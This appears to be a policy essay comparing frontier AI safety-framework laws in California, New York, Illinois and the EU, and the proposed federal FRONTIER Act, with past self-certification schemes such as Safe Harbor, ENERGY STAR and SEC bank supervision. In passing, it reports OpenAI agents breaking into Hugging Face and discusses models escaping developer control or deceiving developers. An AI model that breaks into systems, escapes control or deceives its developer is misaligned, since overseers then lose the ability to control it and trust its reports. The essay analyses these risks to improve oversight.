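Developers can still change their frameworks, which they must review every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear reasons when they loosened theirs in 2025, so the duty to explain is an improvement. But the laws don't require a convincing reason, and the explanation may come too late to matter. On a literal reading, a developer could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and explain the change on 31 March.

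### Who checks and what a breach costs

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Minimum threshold | None | None | None |
| Outside check on compliance | None required | None required | Annual audit |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

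In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The penalties are small for companies of this size, since a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. An attorney general might find several violations in one case, and a public lawsuit would be embarrassing, but a developer that expected to gain a lot from an early release could treat the fine as a business expense.

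The state also has to find out about a breach. California and Illinois protect employees who report one. New York's act has no such protection, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. New York did create an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and developers pay for it. The office can make rules and may consider requiring more reporting and publication, so it could ask for better information without new legislation.

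Illinois went furthest by requiring an independent audit, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as unique among the three laws. Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The attorney general also receives only a redacted version.

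The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and the rest of the section, not whether the framework's thresholds are sensible. An honest auditor would report that Developer B had complied and Developer A had not. Most of an auditor's work in Illinois is to compare a company's conduct with its own document, which answers an objection from a lobbyist for the technology association TechNet. Shaw Local reported the lobbyist's complaint that, without national standards, auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety. That would be a serious problem if auditors had to decide how much risk was acceptable.

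### Provisions that legislators dropped

California's legislature cited developers' voluntary frameworks as a reason to pass a law. It found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". New York adopted almost the same words. This is direct evidence that pledges can be prototypes for law, because legislators identified gaps in an existing practice and made it compulsory.

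The history of the bills also supports the opposite view. CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California's SB 1047 would have required a way to shut models down and placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong industry opposition. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. An early version of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar requirement, which legislators there removed after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

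The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model they determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment replaced much of the act's text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports, and removed the ban on releasing such models.

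New York's case comes close to displacement. A stricter text had already passed both chambers, and the law that replaced it largely codifies what leading developers were doing. But the stricter text's ban applied only if a developer itself found its model too dangerous, so it may have mattered less than it sounds. The companies would probably have opposed bans and audits even if no framework had existed, and Hochul could have vetoed the bill as Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The frameworks gave both governors a milder law that they could sign. Without that option, New York might have ended up with a stricter law or with none.

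### The European Union's code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect the Union as a whole. It treats a developer's own framework as evidence that the developer has met this duty. A developer could therefore follow its framework exactly and still break the Act because the framework was inadequate. In the earlier example, the European Commission could tell Developer B that 40 in 100 was too high.

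The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, companies that sign also commit to writing a framework, but they still define their own risk levels and explain why they accept the remaining risk. CSIS finds that the European regime covers more models, more kinds of risk and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any American state law. The Act itself does not require outside evaluation.

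A company that signs the code can offer its adherence as evidence that it complies with the Act, but the Commission can still find that evidence insufficient. A harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, has a stronger effect. If a company follows one, the law presumes that it meets the duties the standard covers unless the Commission shows otherwise. The Act lets companies rely on the code until a harmonised standard is available.

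| What the developer relies on | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| Its own framework only | It must show by other adequate means that it meets the duties |
| The code of practice | It may use its adherence to demonstrate compliance |
| A harmonised standard | The law presumes compliance with the duties the standard covers |

The code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

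The duties began in August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older ones into line. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself or through experts, and requiring a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in New York or Illinois.

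The Commission still has to decide how much risk is too much, and it has wide discretion under the code to accept a company's own reasoning. If it always accepts that reasoning, the European system will work much like California's, except that the Commission can reject a threshold without waiting for the legislature to change the law.

### Protection from lawsuits in return for a safety document

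A legislature can also reward developers for adopting a standard by protecting them from lawsuits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a separate proposal from the similarly named SB 315, takes this approach. The bill would free a developer from liability for what it calls critical harms if the developer had published a safety protocol and transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

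Suppose an engineer forgets to switch a safeguard back on, and an attacker uses the model to cause a disaster. The victims might be able to prove negligence (ordinary carelessness) but not recklessness, which usually means ignoring a known and serious risk. They could ordinarily seek damages for negligence, but under this proposal they would get nothing from a developer that had published the required documents.

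There is a reasonable argument for some protection of this kind. A company that writes a detailed safety document gives future plaintiffs a list of promises to use against it, so its lawyers may advise it to write as little as possible. Protection makes a detailed document safer to publish and could persuade developers to join a scheme they would otherwise avoid. But it also weakens the legal claims of victims, who had no say in the arrangement. The arrangement would be better if the developer had to satisfy a demanding outside body and lost its protection when that body withdrew its approval.

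The proposal would also treat a developer as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. A company with such an agreement could avoid liability in Illinois even if the state had never examined its safeguards.

The three laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois do not make this exchange. All three state that the new duties add to existing ones and do not limit anyone's existing rights. A developer that followed its framework could tell a court that it had been careful, but the statute would not decide the case in its favour.

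### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The most detailed federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would do more than the state laws to ensure that frameworks are adequate. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Like the state laws, it would require large developers to publish and follow a framework based on the thresholds they use. It would also direct an Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The Under Secretary could then require measurable thresholds, but the bill does not mandate them.

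Large developers would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. A developer would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion developing AI. The organisation would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months. A verifier could tell Developer B that its threshold was too high, which the Illinois auditor has no clear authority to do.

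The bill defines safeguards as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass a simple version of this test, because the expected damage is $10 billion. Many people would consider that chance far too high. The result also depends heavily on who estimates the benefits, and developers tend to be optimistic about their products.

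The FRONTIER Act would also cover more incidents. California's law treats the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, a condition the federal bill does not have. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so California's reporting duty might not have applied unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way another clause describes. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The bill's maximum penalty is $1 million for each day a violation continues.

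According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws allows this.

### Floor and ceiling

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan's office said the laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

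On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. A week later, nobody had published bill text based on it. The bill as introduced would forbid states to demand more than it does on these subjects.

The incident deadlines in this table show the difference. The federal deadline is 72 hours in both versions, and only the clause about state law changes. The last state is invented.

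| State rule | No federal law | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| New York, 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Invented state, 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | 24 hours |

A ceiling would improve on California's rule as much as a floor would, so it would not necessarily weaken protection everywhere. It would displace only the 24-hour rule. This would still be displacement in the full sense, because we could name the stricter standard that would otherwise have applied, and the effect would be more direct than that of any voluntary pledge.

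Critics sometimes understate the case for a ceiling. A developer releases the same model in every state, so under a floor it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, and one legislature would then set policy for the country. The Cato Institute argues that differing local rules for digital technologies create costly confusion and spill over state borders. This argument has more force when two states require incompatible things, such as audits under conflicting standards, than when they set different deadlines. A developer can meet every state's deadline by reporting within 24 hours.

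Cato also describes a compromise in a draft that Anthropic showed to legislators. It would override state law only on issues that the federal bill explicitly regulates, leaving states free to act on others. In the example, though, the compromise would displace the 24-hour rule just as the broader ceiling does, because the federal bill covers incident reporting.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins the House leadership in January 2027, has said he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. But states have limited their own cities' power to regulate AI. California's SB 53 overrides local rules on catastrophic risk adopted since the start of 2025, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models for the state.

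### Enforceable promises or a fixed norm

Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab asked in the Shaw Local report whether these laws would be "a springboard toward stronger, more mature forms of AI governance" or lock in modest standards. So far there is evidence for both outcomes.

The laws have become stricter on procedure with each state. In less than a year, California made frameworks compulsory, New York shortened the reporting deadline and tripled the penalty for repeated violations, and Illinois added the audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records Illinois votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour of the bill. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Illinois lawmakers built on it.

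The same consistency among the three state laws makes it harder for any state to go further. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as a de facto national compliance standard. Industry lobbyists had wanted such a standard, and some of them cited it to oppose the audit requirement. Jeremy Kudon, who represents start-ups, objected that Illinois was breaking the principle that all three states would follow the same framework. He lost that argument, but a state that proposed a minimum threshold would face the same objection, probably from larger companies that supported SB 315.

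The second reading is strongest on thresholds, because no state has required stricter ones. A developer with vague or high thresholds must now publish and explain them, but need not change them. The laws may even encourage vagueness. Five months after SB 53 became law, Anthropic removed its general promise to keep risks below acceptable levels, but it gave other reasons, so this is only weak evidence. A better test would apply the SaferAI criteria to the same companies' frameworks before and after each law took effect, and check whether "will" had changed to "may".

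On balance, the laws look more like early versions that are still being improved than a fixed norm. Further improvement depends largely on whether states remain free to make it. If Congress had adopted SB 53's terms as a federal ceiling in late 2025, Illinois could not have required an audit the following year.

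## When regulators rely on self-certification and when they stop

Officials who enforce the new AI laws will judge developers largely by documents the developers write. Regulators of data privacy, household appliances and investment banks have worked in much the same way, and investigators have documented in detail how three of these arrangements failed. The authorities had understandable reasons for accepting what companies told them, and most kept accepting it long after the first warnings.

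### Why an agency takes a company's word

Regulators may rely on self-certification because they lack the staff to check companies' claims. In 2008 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had about 25 people to supervise five of the country's largest investment banks, while the ENERGY STAR label for efficient products covered more than 40,000 models. Agencies may also lack the expertise, which the company that built a product usually has. Some have no legal power to demand more than a company offers. Others want companies to cooperate, since manufacturers can forgo a voluntary label if they dislike the paperwork. Sometimes the only alternative to accepting a company's word is no oversight. Officials in the defence case gave two of these reasons, cost and doubtful authority.

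An agency may accept a company's declaration without believing it, because it lacks the legal power to do otherwise. Customers and other regulators may still take that acceptance as a judgement that the company is sound. The reason an agency relies on self-certification also affects how it can stop. An agency that is short of staff can charge fees and hire people, but one that lacks legal power has to wait for a legislature to grant it.

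### Safe Harbor for personal data

European law restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate privacy protection, and the United States had no general privacy law. In 2000 the European Commission accepted Safe Harbor, a scheme that let an American company receive data from Europe once it had declared to the US Department of Commerce that it followed seven privacy principles. Refusing the scheme would have obstructed a good deal of trade. In *The US Safe Harbor*, Connolly (2008) called it an uneasy compromise between European legislation and American self-regulation.

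The first warning came within two years, when a 2002 Commission review found that a substantial number of companies were not open enough about their commitments or their privacy policies. A second review, in 2004, examined a tenth of the members and found that fewer than half had published policies reflecting all seven principles. The World Privacy Forum's *The US Department of Commerce and International Privacy Activities* complains that the Commission took no significant action on either study, and finds no evidence that the Department of Commerce ever audited the scheme. In October 2007, the department still claimed that the EU saw Safe Harbor as a "gold standard".

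A year later Connolly, who worked at the consultancy Galexia, checked every entry on the public list. After he removed duplicates, lapsed members and a few irrelevant organisations, 1,109 of the 1,597 entries remained. He tested these against one of the seven principles, on enforcement, looking among other things for a public privacy policy and an affordable, independent body to hear complaints. Only 348 companies passed. Some companies had chosen an arbitration service that charged between $120 and $1,200 an hour, with a four-hour minimum and an additional $950 fee. Another 206 organisations falsely claimed on their websites to be members, and more than half of those claims were over a year out of date.

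The figure of 348 is partly the result of strict marking. Connolly failed 151 companies because their policies were available only with a password or on request, a restriction that may be reasonable if the policy covers only employees' data. He failed another 107 because their arbitrators were expensive. If all of these had passed, the total would have been at most 606, or 55 percent of current members. But he tested only one of the seven principles, so the share that complied fully may have been lower than his figure. Some of the false claims were probably on old web pages that nobody had updated, but they would still have misled European customers.

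The US Federal Trade Commission then took action against six of the false claimants (Galexia, 2010). The Safe Harbor scheme kept growing and had more than 3,000 members by 2013. The European Commission's *Rebuilding Trust in EU-US Data Flows* (2013) says that most members applied the principles, and that those that did not had gained an advantage over European competitors. The Commission kept the scheme and asked for a certain percentage of members to be investigated, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU gives US Safe Harbor another chance*.

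Safe Harbor ended because of a scandal over American surveillance, not over the scheme itself. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the extent of that surveillance, and Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained to the Irish data protection regulator about Facebook's transfers to the United States. SCL's *The EU-US Safe Harbour Decision is Dead. Long Live its Successor?* reports that the regulator rejected his complaint partly because the European Commission had already accepted transfers to Safe Harbor members as adequate. The Commission's acceptance of the label had therefore given the regulator a reason not to investigate.

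In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the Commission's Safe Harbour decision invalid. LSE Media Policy Project's *Safe Harbour Key Aspects of the ECJ Ruling* (2015) explains that the court objected to mass surveillance, the lack of legal redress, and the Commission's failure to examine whether enforcement worked. The court accepted that a country may use self-certification, but said its reliability depends on someone being able to detect and punish violations in practice.

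That left room for another scheme of the same type. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 6 October 2015, C-362/14, Schrems (Safe Harbor)* names the two successors, the Privacy Shield and the current Data Privacy Framework. American companies certify themselves under both, though with more supervision than before.

### ENERGY STAR before and after the test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced ENERGY STAR in 1992 and later ran it with the Department of Energy. The label marks products that use less energy than comparable models, generally 10 to 25 percent less than the federal minimum standard allows. In most categories, manufacturers reported their own figures, and nobody checked them before the product went on the official list. The list mattered because federal agencies had to buy efficient products, which they mostly did by choosing labelled ones, and states were about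 to hand out nearly $300 million in rebates for labelled appliances.

Officials blamed limited resources and other priorities for the lack of checking. The EPA had automated part of the process to save administrative costs, and it tested only high-volume products after they went on sale. Otherwise the agencies counted on manufacturers to test their competitors' products and report cheating. They also thought the threat of prosecution would deter false statements, although the application forms cited the wrong part of the law.

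In June 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, began testing whether ENERGY STAR would accept false claims. Its investigators invented four manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and all four became ENERGY STAR partners within two weeks. The investigators then applied for the label for 20 products that did not exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 applications were approved, two were rejected and three received no answer.

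One of the investigators told Graham, in *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher*, that they began with ordinary products and tried odder ones when the EPA approved those. The agency approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, probably because the energy figures looked plausible and nobody read the description, and an air cleaner whose picture showed a feather duster stuck to a space heater. When a dehumidifier seemed too efficient to be true, officials emailed the invented company to ask whether the figure was right, and accepted the company's assurance that it was.

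Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. This requirement worked only when officials consulted the outside body or required its test, as they did before rejecting a fan and a light bulb. For the air cleaner, they again accepted an email instead of the safety file the form required, and they never answered the fourth application.

The experiment shows that the process could not stop a dishonest applicant, but not how many real manufacturers were dishonest. GAO also did not test the checks that came after a product went on sale. One of those checks had caught a problem when complaints from competitors led the Department of Energy to question how LG tested some refrigerators. The department later ordered LG to remove the label from them. An EPA official said the fake products posed no problem for consumers because they didn't exist, according to Green Building Advisor's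 *The Energy Star Audit Wobble*. That was a poor defence because a real company could have filled in the same forms, and real buyers had already sent enquiries to two of the invented companies.

The EPA's inspector general had already written in 2007 that there was no evidence that self-certification was effective, and *Consumer Reports* criticised the programme in 2008. In December 2009, three months before GAO published its findings, the EPA produced a plan for outside laboratories to test most types of product before certification. GAO's undercover test may therefore have sped up the reform more than it caused it. *Energy Star program is under fire* (Waters, 2010) reported that by early April Senator Susan Collins, who had asked for the investigation, was preparing her own proposals. The agencies tightened approval that month, and from 2011 they required manufacturers to use recognised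 laboratories and outside certifiers.

### Voluntary supervision of investment banks

In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks' trading subsidiaries use their own mathematical models to calculate how much capital they needed, if the banks agreed to let it supervise the whole group, including the parent company. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined. The SEC reviewed the models and received regular reports, so the program involved more supervision than self-certification alone. But Coffee (2009) told the Senate banking committee that the SEC had deferred to the banks' models and so left the banks largely to regulate themselves.

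Two months after Bear Stearns collapsed, SEC chairman Cox (2008) explained in *Address to the Security Traders 12th Annual Washington Conference* that no law required the banks' parent companies to accept supervision, so the SEC had used its power over their trading subsidiaries to bargain for it. The banks also had reason to agree, because a new European directive threatened to restrict their business in Europe unless a regulator supervised the whole group, and European authorities accepted the SEC's programme as equivalent.

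The programme failed publicly over a few days in March 2008. As rumours spread, Bear Stearns' reserve of cash and easily sold assets fell from $12 billion to $2 billion in two days, and JPMorgan bought the bank with support from the Federal Reserve. Bear Stearns had complied with the capital and liquidity rules. Its capital ratio had stayed above the 10 percent at which the Federal Reserve considers a bank well capitalised. The liquidity rule was designed for a crisis in which lenders might refuse unsecured loans for a year but would still lend against good collateral. In March, many lenders refused to do even that. In testimony quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC What Wasn't Working and Why* (2009), Erik Sirri, the official in charge, said supervisors "simply did not anticipate" a run on a firm that met these requirements.

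The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) records that before Bear Stearns joined the SEC's supervision program in November 2005, SEC staff knew that its holdings of mortgage securities had grown beyond its internal limits, that it had too few risk managers, and that some of them lacked expertise in mortgages. Staff did not make it reduce its exposure. The SEC admitted four of the five banks before finishing its inspections, and staff let the banks' internal auditors do work that the rule reserved for external auditors.

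The inspector general was careful not to claim that these lapses caused the collapse, and the popular account that the 2004 rule let the banks borrow recklessly also calls for caution. A Hoover Institution commentary points out that the banks already had high leverage when they joined, some with assets more than 30 times their equity. The old limit had applied only to their trading subsidiaries. The Baseline Scenario's *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (2012) agrees that the rule did not cause the crisis alone, but rejects the claim that it had no effect on leverage.

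In late September 2008, SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the agency's voluntary supervision programme for investment banks. He said recent months had made it abundantly clear that "voluntary regulation does not work", because banks could leave whenever they liked. By then the programme had little left to supervise. Lehman had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under compulsory supervision by the Federal Reserve.

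Cox had an interest in blaming the lack of a law, and he was only partly right. A law might have stopped banks from threatening to leave, but the SEC didn't need a new law to finish its inspections before admitting them. Part of the arrangement survived. *SEC Exemption That Fanned Crisis Remains on the Books*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that the largest firms could still use their own models to calculate their trading subsidiaries' capital.

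### What ended acceptance

| | Safe Harbor | ENERGY STAR | Investment banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies declared | That they followed seven privacy principles | How much energy their products used | How much capital they needed, by their own models |
| Main reason for accepting it | No general American privacy law | Few resources, many products | No legal power over parent companies |
| First known warning | 2002 | 2007 | 2005 or earlier, inside the SEC |
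| What ended acceptance | A court, after a surveillance scandal | An outside test, with reform already planned | The collapse of a bank |
| Time from start to end | 15 years | 18 years | 4 years |
| What came next | More self-certification | Outside testing and certification | Compulsory supervision |

Routine monitoring found problems in all three cases but did not end any of the schemes by itself. It came closest with ENERGY STAR, where the inspector general's criticism preceded the plan for outside testing. Monitoring did end reliance on the European carmakers' agreement, but that agreement had a numerical target, while the Safe Harbor reviewers could only say that compliance was disappointing.

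The different outcomes probably depended more on whether the regulator had an alternative than on how serious the failure was. Connolly found hundreds of real organisations making false claims, yet the scheme lasted another seven years. GAO found only that officials would accept submissions it had made up, and the agencies changed the rules within weeks. ENERGY STAR's managers controlled the label and could send manufacturers to existing laboratories, whereas the Commission would have had to interrupt transfers that thousands of companies used. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that an authority stops accepting declarations when it has something to replace them with.

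The bank programme is also some evidence of displacement. Without the SEC's voluntary programme, the banks might have had to hold extra capital in Europe or create a European holding company that regulators there could supervise. It is less clear whether the programme also delayed an American law. Cox presented it as a partial remedy for a gap that Congress had left, but Congress might have left the gap open even without the programme.

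### Schemes that nobody investigates

These cases are well known because they went wrong, so they do not justify inferring that self-certification usually fails. Suppose 80 of 100 such schemes work well, and investigators look into 12 of the 20 bad ones but only 4 of the 80 good ones. Twelve of the 16 inquiries would find failure. A reader of the reports would conclude that three quarters of the schemes were bad, when only a fifth were.

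But the absence of an inquiry doesn't prove that a scheme works. ENERGY STAR ran for 15 years before the inspector general criticized it in 2007, and the weakness that GAO exploited had existed for computer monitors since the start. A scheme may draw no inquiry because companies comply or because nobody can tell that they don't. Regulators can find out which by testing members at random, including those that nobody has complained about. The Commission asked for something like this in 2013, two years before Safe Harbor ended.

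### CE marking for simple products

For decades, the European Union has let manufacturers of many low-risk goods sold there apply the CE mark themselves, and the system has kept legislators' support. The maker of an electric kettle works out which safety rules apply, tests the design, keeps a technical file and signs a declaration that the kettle complies. No outside body has to approve it. Riskier products, such as gas appliances and most medical implants, need an outside assessment.

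Inspectors regularly find unsafe goods that carry the mark, especially cheap imports. The system is tolerable because errors usually come to light quickly and cost little to correct. If a kettle gives its owner a shock, the owner knows what caused the injury and usually who sold the kettle. A competitor or consumer group can buy one and test it. Because the manufacturer sells thousands of identical kettles, the first few accidents can lead to a recall before most of the harm occurs.

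Suppose 2 in every 100 declarations are wrong, and an outside check before sale would cost $20,000 and catch every wrong one.

| | Kettle | Company holding personal data | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a wrong declaration | $50,000 a month | $50,000 a month | 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster |
| When anyone notices | After 2 months | After 5 years | When the disaster happens |
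| Expected harm per wrong declaration | $100,000 | $3 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm per declaration accepted | $2,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| Is the check worth $20,000? | No | Yes | Yes |

The kettle and the data company do the same harm each month, but the check is worthwhile only for the data company because its error lasts 30 times as long. Noticing the error quickly doesn't help with the AI model because all the harm comes at once. A serious evaluation of a frontier model would cost far more than $20,000, but the benefit also depends heavily on the guessed chance of disaster. If that chance were 1 in 100, a check would be worth up to $2 million for each model.

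### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

Some AI failures, like a faulty kettle, are easy to notice and quick to fix. If a chatbot gives customers wrong information about refunds, they will complain, and the company can fix it within days, so self-declaration may be good enough. The European Union's AI Act also allows it for many systems that the Act itself calls high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. That is harder to defend on these grounds, because an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects may never find out.

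The harms that safety frameworks address are even less like those from a kettle. Outsiders can buy access to a released model, but they usually can't examine unreleased models, versions without safeguards or the developer's full test results. If someone uses a model to plan an attack, investigators may never learn which model it was. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one from people who have already downloaded it.

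Regulators would also learn very little from a clean record. Suppose every developer's declaration was wrong and each model carried the 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster used above. After 100 models, there would still be about a 90 percent chance that no disaster had happened. After years without an accident, officials could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the declarations were sound.

The regulators' reasons for accepting declarations also apply to AI. Developers know their models better than officials do, and companies can leave the American voluntary schemes as freely as the banks could leave the SEC's. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it has the legal power to demand documents and evaluate models. But the SEC had plenty of information about Bear Stearns and did little with it, so legal power and access will not be enough if officials are reluctant to act on what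 they find.

Bear Stearns is also the more worrying precedent because it met the capital and liquidity requirements, which did not cover the event that destroyed it. An honest check would have exposed the invented ENERGY STAR manufacturers, because they lied. But an auditor of the kind Illinois requires, who compares a company's conduct with its own framework, could have certified a bank in Bear Stearns's position as compliant. A developer could likewise pass all its tests for weapons and cyberattacks and still cause a disaster in a way nobody had thought to test.

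Regulators could borrow GAO's method to test whether officials read safety documents carefully. An outside body could send an AI office a safety framework or risk report with serious faults planted in it, such as a threshold that no model could ever reach, and see whether anyone objected. The test would cost very little and wouldn't require a dangerous model, but it wouldn't show whether real developers tell the truth.

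Regulators can learn about a dangerous kettle from the first few faulty ones. The closest equivalent in frontier AI is a near miss, so regulators need to hear about near misses if they are to learn about real failures before a disaster. When a model escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone, there is a chance to correct the mistake before it does harm. California's reporting duty generally leaves out these harmless escapes, and so misses many of the incidents from which regulators could learn with the least harm.

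## Whether outside audits and sanctions make voluntary standards hold

When a company judges its own safety, the usual remedy is to have an outside auditor check it and to punish any breach the auditor finds. This can fail if the auditor depends on the company for work, or if breaches stay hidden and so go unpunished. American chemical makers had neither outside audits nor penalties for more than a decade, nuclear operators have had both, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat faced penalties but hired their own auditors.

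### Responsible Care without an outside check

Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations' environmental codes appear only in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe. The American chemical industry fitted that description in 1989, when its association created Responsible Care. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

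Members had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no limits on pollution. A company could have met the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for poor performance when King and Lenox (2000) examined whether the programme worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

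King and Lenox used federal records from 1987 to 1996 of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's reported emissions with the amount they predicted from its size and line of business, so a plant counted as dirty only in comparison with similar plants.

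In 1990 the 130 participating companies were larger and better known than other chemical companies, and dirtier than others in the same lines of business. This looks like the adverse selection that Edelman found among websites with privacy seals, although the chemical companies may have joined partly to learn from cleaner ones. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies kept joining or that clean ones left.

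The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. It improved faster after 1990 than before, but the acceleration came from companies outside the programme. Members improved no faster than they had before it began, and in the simplest comparison they improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but few companies joined or left during the period, which made an effect of membership hard to detect in this stricter test. The study is therefore good evidence that membership didn't help much but only weak evidence that it did harm.

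King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme did reduce pollution, but comparing members with non-members would miss that benefit.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used facts about a company's other plants to try to separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins. For example, if local pressure in New Jersey gives Dow Chemical a reason to join, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent. The average plant was cutting that figure by 6 percent a year, so joining would have offset about a year of progress.

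Their conclusion depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. In the unadjusted figures, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year from 1990 to 2000, compared with 2.6 percent for non-members. Members may have had more cheap reductions left to make, since they started out dirtier. Still, the programme's defenders would need to explain why two studies with different methods both failed to find a benefit.

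The industry responded that the programme had changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its representative said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included "third-party verification". Basta, writing in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, later called the programme's development remarkable because compliance and auditing had become mandatory. Neither the representative nor Basta offered emissions data to show that the changes worked. Both studies stop before 2002, so they cover only a code without outside checks and can't be used to judge how much certification would have added. A certifier who checks a management system can enforce a pollution limit only if the system contains one.

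### Why nuclear operators police one another

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants, who are harder for executives to mislead than outsiders because they know what a well-run reactor looks like and where to look for problems in a badly run one. The institute tells executives privately how their plants compare with others.

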